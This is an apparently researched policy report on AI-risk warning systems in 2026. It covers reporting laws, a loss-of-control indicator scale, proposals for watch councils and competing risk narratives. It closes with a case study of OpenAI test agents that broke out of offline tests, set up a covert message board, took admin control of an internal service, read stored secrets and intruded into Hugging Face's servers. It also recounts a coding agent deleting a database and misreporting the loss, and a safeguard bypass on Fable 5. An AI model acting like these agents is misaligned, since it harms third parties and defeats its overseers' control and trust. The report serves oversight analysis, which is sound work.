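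Much of the official activity in 2026 was about hacking. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes the June order as a first step towards a government clearinghouse for cyber defence. Later that month, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm government and business defences was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In November, Cantwell and Rounds wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about the same danger (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). This focus is reasonable, since AI's dangerous abilities are easiest to demonstrate in hacking. It also means that the government's new channels will carry reports about software flaws more readily than reports about anything else.

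### What the reporting laws leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report four kinds of incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

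These definitions exclude most near misses. None of the four would cover an agent that broke into a stranger's computers but injured nobody and hid nothing from its developer. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows much of California's approach but gives developers less time to report. The EU Code goes further by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable even if they injure nobody.

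Large developers must regularly send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, information that few other governments get. But the developers write these summaries themselves, under frameworks they also write. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework and follow it, so the state can check whether a company has kept to its own thresholds more easily than whether those thresholds are the right ones. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so the companies' choices have shaped what governments ask about.

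The EU Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, has the best protection against tracking too few dangers. It names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code a few months after it stopped tracking persuasion, so it must still assess harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, for Europe. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

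The Code also tells developers to search for risks beyond the four. They have to consider what else their model might do to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using past incidents and what they know of similar models. Ramsey and Boerner wanted Cold War warning offices to do something similar. The weakness in the Code is that each developer searches its own product, and every new danger it finds gives it more work. A developer that reports no further risks may have searched thoroughly or barely searched. European officials could get some idea by comparing developers' reports, since companies with similar models ought to find similar risks.

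After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, suggested that what policymakers and the public see may be only "the tip of the iceberg". Adding more monitoring offices won't necessarily reveal more if they share sources, as the five Israeli bodies watching Gaza did. If a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, officials in California, New York and the EU will probably miss it too. The American and British institutes are a partial exception because they run their own tests.

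### Seven signs of losing control

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tried to build a warning system for loss of control, a danger that none of these lists covers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it as a state in which an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They developed their framework from interviews, two crisis simulations and four closed discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

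They propose seven indicators. Three concern honesty: scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate; deception; and the manipulation of vulnerable people. Two concern power: resisting shutdown or correction, and acquiring resources without permission. The sixth is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal but behaves well in training because the wrong goal and the intended one coincide there. One model in a video game learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. The last indicator is drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release.

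The observed signs then determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. At Level 1, they have appeared only in research; at Level 2, in isolated incidents in real use; and at Level 3, in consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not assess the world's current level, because they consider that question outside the scope of their research.

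One of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own examples would be hard to classify. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said the deletion couldn't be undone. This was an isolated incident in real use, which suggests Level 2. But concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in one case are all marks of Level 4, and the researchers see three indicators here (deception, self-preservation and scheming). They don't say how many marks a level requires, so two careful officials could rate the same case two levels apart.

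Some of the indications are also weak evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,700 AI-written files, about 12% of which contained security flaws, and treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation. But a careless, harmless tool would be about as likely to write insecure code as a model that humans were losing control of, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. An analyst who counted the finding as a sign of danger would repeat the CIA's mistake over the price of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

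A level will also rise if developers monitor more agents and so find more incidents, even if the models have not changed. Extra satellite photographs of Iraq may have misled American analysts in the same way. A level that is too low is more dangerous, and the world would stay at Level 1 if a model concealed its behaviour well or a company switched off its monitors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want continuous monitoring after release, which would help, but anyone reporting the level should also state how much monitoring it was based on.

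The seven indicators proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would probably miss a slow handover of decisions to AI, because they all describe how models behave. The paper distinguishes losing control of AI from losing control to it, which happens when people gradually give up their say to systems they don't fully understand. To detect this gradual loss, a warning office would also need to watch people, for example by tracking whether officials overrule an AI's recommendations less often over time.

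The scale is also hard to act on. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make this a national priority. But the levels aren't probabilities, so an official who sees the scale at Level 3 can't tell whether the chance is above or below 5%. The levels don't specify who should do what either, although the institute plans to publish advice on reducing the risk.

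### Three plans for a central watch

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, made the most detailed proposal for turning signals into decisions. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), she calls for an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models and models that anyone can download.

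The council would write a classified assessment each week, and one senior White House official would have to decide what to do about it. That official could order more tests, convene an emergency response or go to the president. Easterly thinks the government could set this up without a new agency or law. Her plan would fix a defect in the present system, in which several offices receive reports but none has to decide what to do about them.

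*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, starts from the fact that developers know what their models can do, the government has secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse them, and neither has the other's knowledge. When a dispute over Mythos broke out in June, the two sides had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went. Hersman expects the next crisis to involve biology, where channels built for cyberattacks will not work. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) had already recommended sharing more information with the industry.

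Rosen and Covino propose a hub under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The director's office would combine secret intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and outside testers, and pass warnings to the agencies that defend government networks. It would also draw up indicators that a dangerous ability is near, and tie each to a response agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls. This would spare officials the kind of scramble OpenAI went through over Astra.

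### Who would argue with the watchers?

Of the existing arrangements, Anthropic's has the clearest procedure for outside challenge. If a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence, the company must get a public review of the report from at least one independent organisation. Its November announcement met the first condition. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. They see almost everything and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Anthropic and OpenAI now host outside evaluators with staff-like access, called embedded assessors.

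An Anthropic reviewer has to judge whether the report gives enough information about the identified risks, whether its reasoning is sound and how the company could reduce those risks further. Reviewers don't have to check whether the report omits a danger, though a determined reviewer could still raise an omission, since the report must explain how Anthropic chose which dangers to cover.

Of the three plans, Easterly's council comes closest to questioning its own judgments. Its weekly assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario and the main gaps in what members know. But she wants it to determine which plausible explanation of the signals is the most dangerous, and how the government should act if that explanation were true. This might have helped Israel in 1973, when nobody was required to describe the war that Sadat could fight without bombers. In 2002 the American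 agencies were already presenting the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals from Iraq, and needed somebody to argue for a less alarming one.

A council that asks this question every week will also raise many false alarms. Suppose a serious danger is developing in one week out of 500, and the council catches nine in ten of these dangers but also raises the alarm in one ordinary week out of 20. In ten years it would face about one real danger and sound about 26 false alarms, which would give the White House official good reason to stop listening. Members could make each alarm more useful by writing down the most ordinary explanation alongside the most dangerous one and naming a test that would distinguish them. The council would also need someone with no product to defend, because the companies' leaders would be judging signs of danger in their own models and their rivals'.

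Hersman bases the case for a fusion centre on trust and shared facts. Both would help, but people who trust each other and read the same reports can also make the same mistake. The centre's focus on misuse by hostile states and groups would also draw attention away from models that misbehave without a hostile actor directing them.

Rosen and Covino assign nobody to dispute the hub's estimates. They propose a council that could summon outside experts from a reserve, and those experts might well challenge an official view. But the government would activate the council only after an incident crossed a set level of severity. In September 2023, Israeli officers saw Hamas rehearse its attack and called it training, so a council like that would not have met before the attack.

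## Which stories about AI danger dominate, and what does each make hard to see?

Hacking drew most of the official attention in 2026, but several competing stories about AI influence what people watch for. Each rests on premises that make some signs easy to notice and others easy to miss. The table sets out four alarming stories and a reassuring one.

| Story | Main premise | What its believers watch | What they can overlook |
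|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Attackers with a strong model will find software flaws faster than defenders can fix them | Hacking tests, ways round safeguards | Neglected repairs, and who gains from restricting access |
| Biological misuse | Most would-be attackers lack expertise, and AI will supply it | What models know | What people can do in a laboratory |
| A model that deceives its makers | A model can learn goals nobody intended and hide them during tests | Lying, sabotage, resistance to shutdown | An obedient model in the wrong hands |
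| Race with China | The first country to build the most powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage | Chinese models and chip supplies | Accidents, and dangers inside American companies |
| AI as a normal technology | AI changes the world only as fast as people adopt it | Adoption by firms and effects on jobs | Sudden change inside one company |

### The Mythos episode

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it at first gave the model only to a group of companies that run important systems, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

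In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the model a step up on its predecessors. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In three of ten attempts, it also took over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step task that no model had finished before. The simulation had no defenders, so the result may not carry over to a well-guarded network.

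The institute had also raised its estimate of how fast AI's hacking ability was growing. In November 2025 it thought the ability doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raised the implied yearly gain from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. No other story about AI danger has evidence this direct, because the tests measured something close to the dangerous act.

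On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order on 12 June barring every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

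Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could use one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same demonstration task to eight other models, several much weaker, and that all eight could do it. If so, the government would have received much the same report whether Fable was uniquely dangerous or no worse than models already on sale, so the report was weak evidence of unique danger, with a likelihood ratio close to one. It was better evidence that Fable's safeguards could fail, which mattered because the model behind them was as capable as Mythos 5.

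Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details, so officials may have had other reasons. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic built a filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Users regained access the next day. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than the old one did.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government similarly asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

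While Anthropic's models were off, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies jointly warned about AI's effect on hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged companies to patch faster, disconnect systems that need not be online and replace unmaintained software, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement cites no secret sources. Readers therefore can't tell whether the six officials had separate grounds for alarm or had all read the same public test results.

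### Is it a mistake to concentrate on hacking?

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* on 29 June 2026 in a series modelled on the CIA's Red Cell. The critique objects to the premise that safety depends on keeping powerful models away from bad actors. One researcher estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only six to nine months, so restrictions gain little time. Meanwhile, the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps defend American networks. Restrictions also let a few companies and officials decide who may use the best AI. The government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the June order was partly a punishment.

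The essay's stronger argument is that officials can come to treat a restriction as the defence itself, when its value depends on what defenders do with the extra months. The essay doesn't show that worry about access caused the proposed cut, and it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

People who defend the focus on hacking can reply that a government with few AI experts should put them where somebody has demonstrated a danger. The demonstration led even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally dismisses such fears, to concede that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) also note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that private access during the limited release let Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks find and repair flaws before anyone could exploit them.

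This argument works well for dangers that defenders can deal with quickly once they have seen them. If the most important software can be patched within the six to nine months before similar models become freely available, a warning issued only after a demonstration still comes in time. Old industrial systems may take years to update, so such a warning would come too late for them.

Biology is harder still, and Hersman argues that measures built for cyber threats will not fit it. Cyberattacks are common, so officials know how a new ability leads to harm, and companies and governments already have channels for reporting them. Biological attacks are rare, the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons, and much of the evidence about who wants such weapons is highly classified. She expects officials to face a period of ambiguity in which "anxieties run high and shared context is low". Leicht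 and Phillips-Robins add that vaccines, pathogen surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software patch. They think some of the measures for cyber threats would carry over, including government tests of models before release.

They also worry that a hurried response could discourage companies from disclosing what they find. An executive who had watched the June order shut down a competitor's product might hesitate to tell the government about a new biological ability, and no general rule would require disclosure. They call the result "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to learn about and miss whatever developers conceal.

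### A premise that lasted a few months

The biological story is popular among biosecurity researchers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track the risk. Its proponents argue that many people might want to cause an epidemic but few know how, so a model that can give expert advice removes the main obstacle. The best evidence for this story is how much models know about biology. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes models as performing at expert level in biology, and Hersman cites a benchmark on which they beat 94% of expert virologists.

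*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent did not expect AI to do that until after 2030.

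The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. Most of the experts had expected this to take at least five years.

Unlike the Israeli analysts of 1973, these experts had said in advance how much their estimate should change if their premise proved false. By their own estimate, the risk was now about five times as high. But when the institute surveyed a new panel of 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now covered epidemics that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000 people.

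The two panels included different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the news. The second panel may have trusted companies' safeguards. The first had said that such safeguards, together with checks by firms that sell synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4% even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical frightening event than to the same event once it has happened.

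The later panel made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn three laboratory skills needed to reconstruct a virus, and randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to master all three skills, against 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Four people in the AI group succeeded, compared with the roughly 21 that a 27% success rate would have meant.

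Virologists made the worst predictions, expecting 40% of the AI group to succeed, while superforecasters made the best, expecting 16%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show whether AI helps. Its results, published in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group learned to grow cells, compared with 63% of the others. The models dated from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since. The study also tested novices, while some developers' thresholds concern help for state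 weapons programmes, whose scientists already have laboratory skills.

Specialists had therefore underestimated what models would know and overestimated what beginners could do with that knowledge. People who monitor the risk through knowledge tests will see the danger arriving early, while those who rely on a single laboratory trial may see no danger at all. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the epidemic risk to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others.

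### A model that deceives its makers

Some researchers fear the model itself more than the people who might misuse it. They think training can give a model goals that its makers did not intend, and that a capable model could hide those goals during tests and act on them later. The nonprofit AI Futures Project imagined this in "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

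People who reject the scenario's larger predictions accept part of this story. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", agree with the AI 2027 team that models will continue to misbehave, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that nobody should give current models autonomous control of critical systems. Models also misbehave in ordinary use. One coding agent deleted a company's database and falsely said that the loss was permanent, though this falls far short of concealing a plan for months.

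The story of a deceptive AI can lead evaluators to repeat the mistake American analysts made over Iraq, when they took failed searches for weapons as a sign of concealment. A model that passes a test could be safe or pretending, but a pass should never make evaluators more worried.

A watcher preoccupied with disobedience will also pay less attention to models that do as their users ask. A perfectly obedient model would still help a criminal, or a leader who wanted to cancel an election.

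### The race with China

In the race story, the first country to build the most powerful AI gains a military and economic advantage that others can't overcome. Many American officials believe some version of it. The Trump administration long favoured light regulation in the name of keeping America's lead.

There is good evidence that the competition is close. The Stimson Center's essay describes high-quality, freely downloadable Chinese models spreading through poorer countries, where they are cheaper and easier to adapt than American ones. Computing power is also scarce. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that officials cited a shortage when they delayed giving Mythos to more firms, and that Americans may come to regret having sold chips abroad.

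The evidence that the winner's advantage would last is weaker. If others catch up within six to nine months, being first gives a country a short lead. That lead could become permanent if powerful AI greatly sped up AI research. Belief in a decisive race depends heavily on this assumption, which is contested.

People also use the race to support opposite policies. The Stimson Center's essay uses it to argue for open models, because countries cut off by an American order may turn to Chinese suppliers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins use it to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. The race story can't settle which policy is right, but it makes some questions less likely to come up. An analyst who sees Chinese laboratories only as competitors will ask how good their models are, but may not ask whether their engineers can control them, though an accident there could hurt Americans too. At home,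 officials may hear a warning about an American model as a demand to let China win. Similarly, none of Team B's reviewers of the Soviet threat had the job of asking whether the CIA was already too alarmed.

### The reassuring story

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to change society as gradually. New inventions have little effect until firms reorganise around them, which takes decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* distinguishes this view from the belief that AI is mostly hype and its risks are exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's dangers are real, but that societies have time to build defences.

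The laboratory trial is good evidence for this view, because models that could outscore most virologists gave beginners little help with lab work. Test scores often overstate usefulness in this way. Forecasting research also gives some support for expecting continuity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict many events, and 38 of its questions have since been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than a rule that nothing would change.

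The forecasters did badly on AI in particular because they underestimated its progress. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

The normal view is mostly about how fast the economy will change, and officials can easily mistake it for a view about how fast a danger can appear. Governments began to worry about Mythos when only one company and a few partners had it. A stolen model, or one misused inside the company that built it, could also do great damage before it was widely adopted.

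Kapoor and Narayanan expect change from AI to be slow, but they still want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for secret, rapid progress, which they and their opponents agree could be catastrophic. Someone who takes from their essay only the idea that change will be slow may see no need for these measures.

### What would change their minds?

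In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would settle the matter. Eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks working with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a test of how far such debates can shift beliefs.

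Neither group changed its forecast much. Among the worried participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. Among the sceptics, it rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants became less worried, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI, not anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

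The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the others, but the institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. One answer can't do more because, by Bayes' theorem, raising a sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't.

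The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. Each comparison acts as a starting probability that new evidence can only adjust. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the two groups' estimates were closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried.

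Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams together to write a joint statement after a workshop in July 2025. The teams had spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found hardly any. All of them expected AI to match experts on most existing tests soon, so a record score on such a test can't show which team is right, however much attention it attracts.

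Kapoor and Narayanan did say what would count as evidence against their view. They would accept that it had failed if, within a decade, someone developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. They had doubted that this would lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove external obstacles such as a lack of real-world data.

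The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to make the normal view's objections irrelevant. It gives no equally plain test of its own failure, but a decade without such a loop would count heavily against it, as would automated research that failed to speed up progress. The team does revise its dates. When "AI 2027" came out, its three main authors' median estimates for when AI would be as able as the best humans were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

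Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research is therefore more relevant to the dispute than any test score. But the announcement rested partly on expectations, so each side can still interpret it to fit its own view. The normal view predicts that progress will run into obstacles outside the laboratory, while the AI Futures Project predicts that it will not, so what happens next will be better evidence.

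The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking advocates what would change their minds, and whether they expect that evidence before it is too late to act. A sceptic who is waiting for AI to match humans at everything has a clear answer to the first question, but that evidence would probably come too late.

### Dangers that give few signs

The institute's adversarial collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. A world in which billions of people lived comfortably but no longer decided anything important would not count. The organisers separately asked when AI might replace humans as the main force determining the future, and noted that not every participant would think this bad.

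Gradual loss of human influence is hard to detect because each step looks like ordinary adoption. A ministry lets an AI draft its decisions because the drafts are good, then cuts the staff who used to write them. People who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread through the economy and mostly welcome this, so the same events fit their story. Counting how often officials overrule the AI can't by itself show whether they are losing influence. If officials changed 20% of the drafts in the first year and 2% in the fifth, the drafts may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading them. The ministry could find out by inserting a few drafts with deliberate errors. If officials catch nine in ten, they still control the decisions, but if they catch only three in ten, they are mostly approving whatever they receive.

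A small group could also use AI to seize power. In the past, this required soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. A leader with capable AI agents would need fewer of these people, who are the most likely to raise an alarm. A warning would also have to reach someone outside the plot, but the people who receive it might be part of the plot themselves. An alarm at an AI company currently goes to its chief executive, and the proposed councils and hubs would report to the White House or the intelligence agencies.

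Restricting access to a powerful model is weak evidence of a government's motives, because a careful government would do it and so would one that wanted the model for itself. How the government restricts access is better evidence, since officials who care mainly about safety have little reason to object to published standards that apply equally to every company. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing the government's review in June depended at least as much on good relations with the White House as on safety. Anthropic called for a fair and transparent process set out in law.

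Companies hold this kind of power too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it passed some risky requests to a weaker model and told the users it had done so. But according to the Stimson Center's essay, it gave no notice when it switched users whose requests looked like attempts to train other models on Fable's answers. AI researchers protested, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. None of the usual warning systems covers a company that quietly gives some people worse answers than others.

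The AI Futures Project and the Stimson Center's essay both recommend spreading control of AI widely, but they start from opposite positions. In July 2026 the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The Stimson Center's essay opposes tight restrictions on today's models. If they are right about spreading control, someone needs to record who has access to the most capable models, who decides on that access, and how often those decisions are secret. No government or company is known to publish such a record.

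## Which warnings did OpenAI have before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. Instead, without any human telling them to, the agents worked together, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

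OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Most of what outsiders know about the earlier signs comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

### Late May: agents leave notes

In May, some agents in training couldn't finish their tasks because they couldn't access files they needed. On 12 May one of them left a note on an internal service that many agents used, asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found notes there and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

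OpenAI has not said which team this was, how it classified what it saw or whom it told. Together, the two problems meant that other agents could learn whatever one agent discovered about getting out, though either problem alone could pass for a flaw in the set-up. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run had used other people's accounts to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed this at the time.

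### 27 June: an alert with an explanation

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI staff probably reasoned that a hacking test would be expected to set off a hacking alarm, which is a fair reason to give the alarm little weight. That reasoning doesn't apply to the message board, because nothing in the test called for agents to talk to one another.

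Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents seriously exceed their limits in one hacking test out of 100, and that these tests are three times as likely as ordinary ones to set off a network alert. An alert then raises the chance of serious trouble from 1% to about 3%. If agents are also 30 times as likely to set up a secret message board in these tests, finding a board as well raises the chance to about 48%. The responders knew about both the alert and the board, so they could have treated the alert as routine and still stopped the test because of the board.

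### 5 July: repairing the damage

The agents used the internal service so heavily that it collapsed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and WIRED notes that OpenAI hasn't explained the delay. Responders found an unauthorised account and other changes showing that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed the next day.

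OpenAI classified the event as a security compromise and repaired it competently. The rebuild also accidentally wiped the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders handling the response did not know the board existed or what it meant. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, later wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now".

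Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI researchers in early August, had given a slightly different impression. It said the company cleared the message board, believed the problem was fixed and resumed training. If the later account is right, the leaders thought they had fixed a software vulnerability and could not have known that the larger problem remained.

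OpenAI mainly missed what the warnings implied about the agents. The internal research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Closing one route would not change what agents trained this way did when they got stuck, and someone could have asked what they would try next. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), and they had a new message board later that day.

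### The break-in and the week after

OpenAI's published timeline lists no alarm between 7 July, the date of the restart, and 19 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face told the police before it knew who was responsible. On 16 July, it announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack.

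OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It was treating the attack as someone else's, even though it had restarted its hacking tests only four days before the break-in and had just repaired an internal service that its agents had compromised. Searching its own records for traffic to Hugging Face would have taken little effort. The search would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI.

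On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity on the same internal service. Staff did not yet connect this with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool.

The companies made the connection on 20 July, almost by chance. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. It isn't public when Hugging Face first noticed that name, so it's unclear whether a fuller conversation on 17 July would have revealed the connection.

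### What did the staff think they were seeing?

The record shows that some employees knew about the message board by late May and others by 27 June, but it does not show why the board's significance did not reach the people leading the response on 5 July. When WIRED asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

Staff may have mistaken misbehaving models for a fault in the infrastructure. The repairs support this inference, since they changed the service and its credentials and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, nothing about the agents. OpenAI also admitted later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the July break-in "primarily as a security issue", and only afterwards as the work of models using illegitimate strategies on hard tasks. If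 OpenAI still thought this way after 20 July, it probably did on 5 July too.

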